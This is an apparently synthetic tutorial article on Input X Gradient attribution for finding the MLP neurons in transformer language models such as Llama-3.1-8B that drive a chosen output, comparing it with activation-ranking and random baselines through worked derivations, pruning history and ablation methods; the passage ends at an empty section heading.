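# Input X Gradient Attribution for Finding the Neurons That Drive a Model's Output, Compared with Activation and Random Baselines

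## Neurons, gradients and what it means to drive an output

Input X Gradient estimates how much each internal unit of a neural network contributes to one of the network's outputs. Each unit's score is its current value times the gradient of the output with respect to that value, and researchers rank units by score to find the few that matter most for a particular answer. Much of the recent work with such scores concerns language models and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. People choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training determines what the finished network computes, so finding the parts that produce a given answer requires measurement. Testing whether Input X Gradient picks out the right parts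 requires specifying what a unit is, which output is being studied and what it means for a unit to "drive" that output.

### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of everything the earlier components have produced. This sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities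 for the next token.

The neurons lie in the middle of the MLP. The MLP multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, which brings it back to the length of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the long vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Its activation, written *h*, is the number in that entry for a given input at a given token position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, pair each neuron with two sets of weights: incoming weights, which determine the activation, and an outgoing vector, which the activation scales. With *v*ⱼ for the outgoing vector of neuron *j*, the down-projection amounts to a sum:

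MLP output = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each neuron thus adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in a varying amount. At an activation of zero it adds nothing.

Llama-3.1-8B is an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the 8B model, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and an MLP hidden layer of 14,336 neurons in each layer, for a total of 458,752 neurons. Like many recent models, it has a gated MLP, in which two matrices produce two vectors and one of them goes through the nonlinearity. Each neuron's activation is the product of its entries in the two resulting vectors, and it can be negative or positive.

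The neuron's position before the down-projection matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of units that carry subject–verb agreement. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they took them from the MLP's hidden layer than when they took them from its output. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of the hidden layer separately, which gives individual entries a special role that entries of the output lack. They also count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, since its activation differs between positions.

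### The target and the gradient

A forward pass is one run of the model on a prompt, from tokens to logits. It produces about 128,000 logits at every position, but an attribution score explains a single number, called the target, *F*. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the log probability of the token that the model ranks first. Arora and colleagues use the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". These targets measure different things. A neuron that raises the logits of both verbs equally has no effect on the difference, though it may well raise the probability of "are" by making words other than these two verbs less likely.

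The gradient of the target with respect to a neuron, ∂*F*/∂*h*, is the rate at which *F* changes as the activation changes slightly. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.005. One backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, whereas estimating them by changing each activation slightly and rerunning the model takes a separate run for every neuron.

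It does so by applying the chain rule from the output end. A survey, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), works through the example *y* = ln(*x*₁) + *x*₁*x*₂ − sin(*x*₂) at *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 5. The forward sweep computes and stores every intermediate value, ending with *y* = 11.652. The reverse sweep starts with the derivative of *y* with respect to itself, which is 1, and works back through the operations one at a time. The variable *x*₂ affects *y* through the product at a rate of 2 and through the sine at a rate of −cos 5, about −0.28, so its derivative is about 1.72. The same sweep gives the derivative for *x*₁, which is 5 from the product plus 0.5 from the logarithm, or 5.5. It also gives the derivative of *y* with respect to every intermediate value.

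Neurons are intermediate values of just this kind. Suppose the backward pass has come down from *F* to the residual stream just after some MLP, and has there a vector *g*, the gradient of *F* with respect to each of the 4,096 entries. Neuron *j* reaches the rest of the model only through the term *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ in the sum above, so its gradient is the dot product of its outgoing vector with *g*:

∂*F*/∂*h*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ · *g*

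The backward pass uses one vector *g* for all 14,336 neurons of the layer at that position, then continues to the layer below, reusing what it has already computed. Computing the whole gradient takes a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, however many variables there are. The 2015 survey puts the multiple at typically two to three and always below six, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at often four to five. The saving depends on *F* being a single number, because every further output needs its own backward pass. The method also takes extra memory, because the computer has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

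### Driving as a causal notion

A gradient describes the response to a very small change. To say that a neuron drives an output is to say something about a larger one: force the activation to another value, let the rest of the model run as usual, and the output changes. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as

Δ*F* = *F*(do(*h* ← *h̃*)) − *F*(*h*)

where *h̃* is the replacement value and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets, as opposed to one that the experimenter merely observes.

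The distinction comes from causal inference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, the activations and the refusal are associated, but an earlier layer could be causing both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the evidence is interventional and supports a causal claim, though only for the edit and prompts tested. It does not establish that these activations are the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the result will hold on new kinds of prompt. From here on, "driving an output" has this interventional sense, with the same limits.

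Replacing an activation in this way is called ablation, and types of ablation differ in the replacement value they use. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a set of prompts. Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, sets it to the neuron's activation on a second prompt that differs from the first in a chosen respect, such as "The parent" in place of "The parents".

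The choice of replacement activation can change the measured effect substantially. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on "The parents", 2.5 on "The parent" and 2.0 on average, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Zero ablation lowers this difference by 1.2, mean ablation by 0.4 and counterfactual ablation by 0.2, because each uses a different activation to represent the neuron's absence. Attribution scores also depend on this reference value.

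Zero ablation is simple, and it removes everything the neuron adds to the residual stream. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. If a neuron sits near 2.0 on almost all text, later layers may depend on the constant it contributes, and zeroing the neuron removes that constant too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zero ablation typically puts a network into states that never occurred in training. Mean and counterfactual ablation stay closer to ordinary activations. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant.

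Counterfactual ablation is the most selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark, and replacing them with those from an Italian version of the original sentence shows which deal with the language. However, a person has to construct the pairs, and many behaviors may have no suitable pair.

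Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how far the ablation methods agree. They ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The ranking of components under counterfactual ablation correlated at 0.825 with the ranking under mean ablation and at 0.590 with the ranking under zero ablation. They attribute part of the problem to the replacement value, which deletes information about the input but may also insert false information, an effect they call spoofing. When they searched for the constant that did the least damage, the damage for the median component was 11.1 percent of what zero ablation had caused, so most of the zero-ablation effect came from spoofing. These components are large, and the problem may be smaller for single neurons.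 Still, a score can look good or bad partly because of the ablation method used to test it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of neurons is necessary for an output if removing the set changes the output, and sufficient if keeping the set and removing the others preserves it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. If a later component needs both neuron A and neuron B, as in an AND gate, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. If it needs only one of them, as in an OR gate, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. An experimenter who removes them one at a time will then see no change in the output and may conclude that neither matters.

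Shilov and colleagues found something close to the second case in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons, spread over six layers, promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers measured the effect of ablation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal next-token prediction. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that score highly on a large share of all prompts, and zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053. The group is therefore both necessary and sufficient within its layers. Its individual neurons are redundant, however. With the rest of those layers already ablated, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about where it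 had been. Other groups can be less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

If a layer hardly affects the prediction, any set of its neurons will appear sufficient in a sufficiency test, even the empty set. Shilov and colleagues therefore also ablate the layers in full, including the group, and count the group as sufficient only where that ablation disturbs the prediction.

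Arora and colleagues put both properties on a common scale. Write *F*(all) for the average target in the intact model, *F*(none) for its value with every candidate unit ablated, and *F*(*S*) for its value when only the set *S* is left intact. Then

faithfulness = [*F*(*S*) − *F*(none)] / [*F*(all) − *F*(none)]

and their second measure, completeness, is the same fraction with the units outside *S* left intact and *S* itself ablated. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only *S* left and 0.4 with only *S* removed, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness 0.1.

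### The cost of testing every neuron

If ablation decides whether a neuron drives an output, we could ablate every neuron and record the results, but each ablation takes its own forward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 458,752 runs for one prompt at one token position, and about 470 million for all positions of a 1,024-token prompt. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons across positions for a prompt of that length in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Shilov and colleagues searched 30 layers on ten million prompts. Testing each neuron directly would have taken them more than four trillion runs, even at the final token alone. Single ablations would not have been enough either, because some neurons can compensate for one another. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 105 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of six.

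Gradient-based scores need far less computation. With zero as the reference value, one forward and one backward pass score every neuron on a prompt, and a counterfactual reference adds one more forward pass. Because the scores are estimates, Kramár and colleagues use them to rank units, then test the top-ranked ones first by ablating them. A score's usefulness depends on how many of the important neurons it ranks near the top.

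Activation ranking orders neurons by the size of their activations, or by another activation statistic, without using the output. Ranking by gradient alone orders them by how steeply the target changes with a slight change in each neuron's activation. Input X Gradient multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient. A random baseline picks neurons at random and ablates them in the same way as the selected set.

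## The case for Input X Gradient

The product of a neuron's activation and its gradient estimates how much setting the neuron to zero would lower the target. Neither factor measures an effect on the output by itself. The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it is exact when the target is linear in the neuron's activation between zero and its current value.

### Deriving the score

Hold the prompt fixed and regard the target as a function of a single neuron's activation, with the later layers free to respond to whatever value it takes. The intact model gives *F*(*h*) and zero ablation gives *F*(0). Taylor's theorem relates the two:

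*F*(0) = *F*(*h*) − *h* · ∂*F*/∂*h* + ½*h*² · *F*″(ξ)

The gradient here is the one at the neuron's actual activation. *F*″ is the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes, and ξ is some value between 0 and *h*. Dropping the last term, called the remainder, and rearranging gives

*F*(*h*) − *F*(0) ≈ *h* · ∂*F*/∂*h*

The left side is the drop that zero ablation causes, and the right side is the Input X Gradient score. A positive score predicts that the target will fall when the neuron is set to zero, and a negative score predicts a rise. The score is in the same units as the target, so if the target is the difference between two logits, a score of 1.2 predicts that the difference will fall by 1.2.

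The approximation follows the tangent to the curve at *h* back to zero. It is exact if the curve is straight over that stretch, because the second derivative is then zero. Suppose that *F* = 0.5*h* + 0.1*h*² and *h* = 2. The gradient is 0.9 and the score is 1.8, but zeroing the neuron lowers *F* from 1.4 to 0, so the score is 0.4 too high. This error is the remainder, ½ × 2² × 0.2, where 0.2 is the second derivative. With the same curvature, an activation twice as large would produce four times the error. The estimate is therefore least reliable for strongly active neurons, whose large activations also help them rank near the top.

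Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues derived the score this way in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They left out the remainder mainly because it takes a lot of computation, but also because their networks used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so if the target is also linear in the network's last layer, the estimate is exact as long as zeroing the neuron switches no later unit on or off.

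Transformers have more sources of curvature. A neuron's own contribution to the residual stream, *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, is proportional to its activation, so all the curvature comes from later components. These include attention, later MLPs, the steps that rescale the residual stream and, if the target is a log probability, the conversion of logits into probabilities. Where the output has flattened out, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the neuron would change the output.

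Adding the scores of several neurons estimates the effect of zeroing them together only if the neurons do not interact. If *F* = *h*₁*h*₂ and the activations are 2 and 3, then *F* is 6 and each neuron's score is also 6. Each score equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, because *F* is linear in either activation while the other stays fixed. But zeroing both neurons lowers *F* by 6, not by 12, the sum of the scores. Molchanov and colleagues assume independence in their derivation but acknowledge that the parts of a real network depend on one another.

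### Three neurons, three orders

To see how the product of activation and gradient differs from either factor, suppose the target is *F* = 0.1*h*₁ + 1.5*h*₂ − 2*h*₃. If the three neurons have activations of 10, 2 and 1, then *F* = 1 + 3 − 2 = 2.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| *F* after zeroing the neuron | 1 | −1 | 4 |
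| Drop in *F* | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Ranking the neurons by activation gives the order 1, 2, 3, and ranking them by gradient size gives 3, 2, 1. Ranking them by the absolute product gives 2, 3, 1, the only order that matches the sizes of the ablation effects. Neuron 1 is very active, but the target hardly depends on it. Neuron 3 has the steepest gradient, but it has little activation for ablation to remove. The product had to match the ablation effects here because *F* is linear. In a real model, we would have to measure how well they match.

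Another advantage of the product, which also holds in nonlinear models, is that it does not change when a neuron is rescaled in a way that leaves the model's output the same. In a gated MLP, one of the two factors in a neuron's activation comes from a plain matrix multiplication. If we multiply the neuron's weights in that matrix by ten and divide its outgoing vector by ten, the model's output does not change. The activation becomes ten times as large and the gradient a tenth as large, so the Input X Gradient score stays the same, but the neuron may move up a ranking by activation and down a ranking by gradient although its role has not changed.

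### Origins in pruning

The idea began with pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed trimming the least relevant units, both to improve a network and to understand its behavior. A unit's relevance is the network's error without the unit minus its error with it (Reed and Marks, *Neural Smithing*, 1999). To avoid a separate run for every unit, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's activity by a gate α, equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is removed, and approximated relevance using the derivative of the error with respect to α. For a unit with activity *h*, the chain rule gives the derivative of *F*(α*h*) at α = 1 as *h* · ∂*F*/∂*h*. Apart from its sign, their approximation was therefore activation times gradient, with the training error as the target.

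*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) used a Taylor series to estimate each weight's saliency, defined as the change in training error when the weight is deleted. The method prunes after training has converged, when the gradient of the average error is zero, so it drops the first-order term and keeps the second-order one, which is half the second derivative times the square of the weight. In a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten digits, deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same chart. The summed saliencies predicted the error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, after which higher-order terms and interactions between the deleted parameters became more important.

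Molchanov and colleagues went back to the first-order term and applied it to feature maps. A feature map is the grid of values that a convolutional network produces by sliding one filter across an image. They observed that the first-order term averages out to zero over the training examples but is not zero on individual examples, so its absolute value is still informative. Ordinary training already computes everything needed for this score. Their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to estimate saliencies as the first-order score, although they noted that a better one might take only 50 percent longer.

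*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) applied the same method to interpretability. It replaced the training loss with the activation of a chosen internal feature, so that pruning leaves a small subnetwork that computes this feature. One feature in AlexNet, an image classifier, had 12,864 kernels (small grids of weights) before it in the network. A circuit of 13 of these kernels produced activations that correlated highly with the feature's original activations.

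### Relevance propagation gives the same product

A separate line of research scored a network's inputs, to show which pixels of an image or letters of a DNA sequence a prediction depended on. Early saliency maps shaded each pixel by the size of its gradient. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved such maps substantially, and they interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. They used it only as a comparison for the method they recommended, DeepLIFT, which they designed for cases where the gradient vanishes.

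They also proved that the product is equivalent to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that does not obviously use gradients at all. LRP treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out backward, one layer at a time. Suppose unit *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and a connection of weight *w*ᵢⱼ to unit *j* in the next layer. It receives a share of *j*'s relevance in proportion to its part in *j*'s total input *z*ⱼ:

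*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

The proof assumes that all activation functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU, and that *z*ⱼ includes the unit's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs. Practical versions of LRP also add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and the proof takes the limit as that number approaches zero.

For an active ReLU, the activation equals the total input, so *a*ⱼ can replace *z*ⱼ. Going back two layers, from an output unit *k* through the units *j* to unit *i*, gives

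*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *a*ⱼ) · (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / *a*ₖ) · *R*ₖ

The two *a*ⱼ cancel, and in a deeper network the same happens at every intermediate layer. If LRP starts with a relevance equal to the output itself, *R*ₖ = *a*ₖ, the last denominator cancels too:

*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*w*ⱼₖ

The sum adds the products of the weights along each path from *i* to *k*. The chain rule computes ∂*a*ₖ/∂*a*ᵢ in the same way, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1. An inactive ReLU has an activation of zero and passes back no gradient, so its relevance is zero under either method. The relevance is therefore the activation times the gradient.

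For example, LRP and Input X Gradient give the same scores in a small network without biases. Let *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = 1, let two ReLUs compute *b*₁ = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂ = 5 and *b*₂ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 3, and let the output be 2*b*₁ − *b*₂ = 7. LRP assigns 10 to *b*₁ and −3 to *b*₂. It then gives *a*₁ 6/5 of 10 and 2/3 of −3, for a total of 10, and gives *a*₂ −1/5 of 10 and 1/3 of −3, for a total of −3. The gradients of the output with respect to *a*₁ and *a*₂ are 5 and −3, and multiplying them by the activations also gives 10 and −3. These scores add up to the output of 7.

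Scores that add up to the output do not always predict the effect of ablation accurately. Setting *a*₂ to zero raises the output from 7 to 10, as its score of −3 predicts. But the output falls to −1 when *a*₁ is set to zero, a drop of 8 instead of the 10 its score predicts, because the input to *b*₁ becomes negative and its ReLU outputs zero. The proof also does not apply to transformers, because their attention and smooth activation functions are not piecewise linear.

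### Names and software

The product has several names. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) calls it Gradient×Input, DEEL calls it *Gradient ⊙ Input*, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Hamblin and colleagues call their version ActGrad. The names are most likely to mislead readers in Captum, a popular attribution library for the deep learning framework PyTorch.

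The class described in Captum's *Input X Gradient* gives each of the model's input values a score. In a language model, those values would be the entries of the vectors that represent the tokens, not neurons. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists Layer Gradient X Activation as the analog for hidden layers. Captum also has "neuron attribution" methods, but they measure how much each input affects one chosen neuron, not how much that neuron affects the output.

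Users of the layer version also have to choose the right place in the model to score. Captum can score either the input or the output of a component, and scores the output by default. The neurons are the input to the down-projection, so using the default setting on that component would score the MLP's output instead. Another setting turns off the multiplication and returns the gradient alone.

Some papers, such as *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025), define the neuron in a gated MLP as the factor that comes from the plain matrix multiplication, not as the product of both factors. Both definitions give the same Input X Gradient score. If *u* is that factor, *s* is the other, and *h* = *us* is their product, then *u* · ∂*F*/∂*u* = *us* · ∂*F*/∂*h* = *h* · ∂*F*/∂*h*.

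### Computing the score, step by step

The first choice is the target, the quantity from which the backward pass starts. Besides the log probability of the top prediction, Shilov and colleagues tried the log probability of the token that actually follows in the text, and the margin between the top two predictions. The log probability of the actual next token is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, so this target gives the score used in pruning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared the neurons that matter for 46 language and reasoning tasks. Its target is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to a slightly altered version of the problem.

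A log probability depends on all the logits. With *z*ₖ for the logit of token *k*, *p*ₖ for its probability and *y* for the chosen token,

∂log *p*ᵧ/∂*h* = ∂*z*ᵧ/∂*h* − Σₖ *p*ₖ · ∂*z*ₖ/∂*h*

A neuron that raises every logit equally correctly scores zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. As *p*ᵧ approaches 1, however, the two terms on the right become equal and every neuron's score shrinks, so prompts on which the model is nearly certain contribute little to an average. To avoid this, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing contributions to the inputs of the final function.

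Multiplying each activation from the forward pass by its gradient from the backward pass gives a signed score for each neuron at each token position. The sign separates neurons that support the target from those that oppose it. Han and colleagues keep only positive scores, while Shilov and colleagues select both kinds by taking absolute values. In the three-neuron example, the top two are neurons 2 and 1 by signed score and neurons 2 and 3 by absolute score. Keeping only neurons 1 and 2 gives *F* = 4, twice the original value, because neuron 3, which opposes the target, is removed. Keeping only 2 and 3 gives *F* = 1. Signed scores are suited to finding neurons that promote an answer, but reproducing the model's output, including its degree of confidence, also requires keeping the neurons that oppose it. In pruning, Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy by ranking on the absolute change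 in loss than on the signed change, even though the signed ranking favors removing parts whose presence raises the loss.

Researchers must also choose which token positions to score. A backward pass from the final position also gives gradients at earlier positions, because attention carries information forward from them. Shilov et al. and Han et al. score only the final position. Every prompt has one, so prompts of different lengths are easy to combine, but the method misses neurons that contribute at earlier positions. In "2+5=", an example from Shilov et al., some neurons might respond to the numbers as they appear and others might add them at the end.

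When a researcher combines a neuron's scores across positions, the result depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging or summing. If the scores are +3 at one position and −3 at another, their sum is zero, which is the right first-order estimate for ablating the neuron at both positions because the two effects cancel. Averaging the absolute values gives 3, which reflects the effect of ablating one position at a time. Molchanov and colleagues average over the positions of a feature map and then take the absolute value, whereas Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value at each position first.

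Scores can also cancel across prompts. A neuron that scores +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest has a strong effect on every prompt, but its average score is zero. Here the cancellation comes only from the averaging, because each prompt has its own output.

When the target is the training loss *C*, this cancellation is systematic. The loss depends on a neuron's outgoing vector *v*ⱼ only through the term *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, and with *g* for the gradient at the residual stream, the chain rule gives

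*v*ⱼ · ∂*C*/∂*v*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ · *g*) = *h*ⱼ · ∂*C*/∂*h*ⱼ

At a minimum of the training loss, the left side averages to zero over the training data, so the neuron's signed score does too, however important the neuron is. Molchanov and colleagues therefore take the absolute value on each example before averaging over examples. If a neuron's scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The resulting ranking reflects how much each neuron's effect varies between examples.

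Signed sums can still be useful if the target means the same thing on every prompt. Suppose the target is the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's, on equal numbers of singular and plural sentences. A neuron that raises "are" relative to "is" by the same amount on every sentence scores positive on the plural sentences and negative on the singular ones, so its total is about zero. A neuron that does this only after plural subjects has a positive total. Adding signed scores filters out constant biases, which do not help the model produce the right verb.

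One very large score can also raise a neuron's average enough to put it near the top. Saki Norouzi and colleagues counted how often neurons scored highly instead, when they studied which neurons in Llama-3-8B matter for predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They kept the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer on every prompt, then selected the 100 that appeared most often for each word class. They used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, but the counting would work the same way with Input X Gradient.

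The final step is to rank the neurons, either across the whole model or within each layer. The scores all estimate changes in the same target, so in principle they are comparable across layers. Han and colleagues rank globally and keep the top 0.1 percent, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Shilov and colleagues keep five neurons in each of 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. This ensures that every layer is represented, but it also includes neurons with negligible effects from layers that hardly matter.

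The scale of raw scores varies with depth, so Molchanov and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, then rank the results globally. If one layer has scores of 3 and 4 and another has 0.3 and 0.4, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8. This helps if the gradients exaggerate the difference between the layers, but it also removes the tenfold difference if that difference was real.

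### A second input in place of zero

Nothing in the derivation requires the reference value to be zero. Following the tangent to any other value *h̃* gives

*F*(*h*) − *F*(*h̃*) ≈ (*h* − *h̃*) · ∂*F*/∂*h*

If *h̃* is the neuron's average activation, the score estimates the effect of mean ablation. If *h̃* is the neuron's activation on a second prompt, the score estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation, and the method is called attribution patching. In the earlier example with "The parents" and "The parent", the neuron scores 1.2 when *h̃* is zero, 0.4 when it is the average activation, and 0.2 when it is the activation on the second prompt. These scores match the three ablation effects because the output in that example is linear in the neuron's activation.

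Han and colleagues use attribution patching on pairs such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", where the correct verb changes from "are" to "is". A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the target is sensitive to that activation. Many neurons may respond to the difference between "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb, and the gradient filters them out. Han and colleagues avoid zero as a reference because it lies outside the range of natural activations. However, when they ablated the selected neurons, mean and zero ablation gave similar results to counterfactual ablation.

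A closer reference value also reduces the error of the estimate, since the remainder is now ½(*h* − *h̃*)² · *F*″(ξ). For the curve *F* = 0.5*h* + 0.1*h*² at *h* = 2, a reference of 1 gives an estimate of 0.9 and a true drop of 0.8. The error is 0.1, or 13 percent of the true drop, compared with 0.4, or 29 percent, for a reference of zero.

However, attribution patching only measures the effects of activation differences between two prompts. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero, even if the model cannot produce the answer without it. In the "keys" example, this would exclude any neuron that promotes verbs in general after a noun phrase. Input X Gradient would include such a neuron if the target were the log probability of "are". Input X Gradient also needs no second prompt, so Shilov and colleagues could apply it to ordinary text.

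## The case for ranking neurons by activation

To rank neurons by activation, one runs a forward pass on some text, records the activations and sorts them. Zhang and colleagues, who call this magnitude analysis, say it scales well because it needs neither a backward pass nor a trained classifier. It also needs no target, so one ranking can serve many purposes. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses activations to find training text that resembles a chosen benchmark. The researchers ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, over 150 billion tokens and stored the 20 strongest neurons per layer for each document. This took 192 GPU-hours, and they can reuse the stored lists for any number of benchmarks. A gradient-based score would require another backward pass over all the text for each new target.

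Some tasks also have no obvious target for the gradient. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, read text in them, caption them and match them to descriptions. A short answer has a logit to explain, but an image can have many acceptable captions. Activation statistics are easy to compare across the four tasks because they don't require choosing a target. Wang and colleagues tested a gradient-based ranking only on question answering.

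Activations also show what a neuron responds to. Zhang and colleagues describe how Lai and colleagues (2024) compared neurons' average activations on texts in two styles, such as positive and negative, to find neurons specific to one style. The gradient doesn't help identify what a neuron detects, because it measures how the output depends on the neuron.

For finding the neurons that drive an output, the best argument for activations concerns neurons at or near zero. With zero as the reference value, a neuron at zero contributes nothing, and both its activation and its Input X Gradient score are zero. The two rankings are also related for active neurons. A neuron's gradient is the dot product of its outgoing vector *v* with *g*, the gradient at the residual stream, so

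∣*h* · ∂*F*/∂*h*∣ = ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖ · ‖*g*‖ · ∣cos θ∣

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and θ is the angle between *v* and *g*. All neurons in a layer share the same *g* at a given position, and the cosine is never larger than 1. The product ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖ therefore sets a ceiling on a neuron's score. If it is small, the score must be small too, but if it is large, the score can still be close to zero. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, so there is plenty of room for neurons to differ in this factor. Activation ranking works to the extent that they differ more in the other two.

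The argument fails for other reference values. If a neuron's activation is usually 2.0 but drops to zero on one prompt, mean ablation raises it back to 2.0 and may well change the output, even though a ranking by size puts the neuron last.

### Variants of activation ranking

Researchers use several activation statistics. In the table, μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over a body of text.

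| Ranking | Score of a neuron |
|---|---|
| Mean activation | average of *h* over prompts |
| Mean absolute activation | average of ∣*h*∣ over prompts |
| Standardized activation | ∣*h* − μ∣ / σ |
| Output-weighted activation | ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖ |
| Firing frequency | share of prompts or tokens with *h* > 0 |
| Difference in means | average of *h* on set A − average of *h* on set B |

The choice of activation statistic matters most in gated MLPs, where activations can be negative. A neuron with an activation of +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half has a mean activation of zero and a mean absolute activation of 3. Its firing frequency is 50 percent, even though zeroing it removes an equally large contribution on every prompt.

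Standardizing shows how unusual an activation is for that neuron, which keeps neurons from ranking high just because they are always strongly active. But it can also promote neurons that hardly matter. If a neuron's standard deviation is 0.01, a deviation of 0.05 from its mean gives a standardized activation of 5, however little the neuron adds to the residual stream. Output weighting ranks neurons by ∣*h*∣ · ‖*v*‖, the size of the activation times the norm of the neuron's output weights. This product stays the same if the activation is scaled up and the output weights are scaled down by the same factor, a change that doesn't affect the model's output.

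Studies use different "activation-based" baselines, so a poor result for one need not apply to the others. Shilov and colleagues tested absolute activation, output-weighted activation and absolute standardized activation, all of which produced groups that explained far fewer prompts than gradient-based scores did. *NEAT* (2025), which looks for neurons tied to particular concepts, has separate baselines for ∣*h*∣, ‖*v*‖ and their product. The ‖*v*‖ baseline depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) treats raw activation as proportional to importance and compares it with gradient × activation, among other methods. Wang and colleagues use mean activation, the probability that a neuron is active, and the entropy of that probability, which indicates how evenly a neuron's activity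 is spread.

### Active but irrelevant

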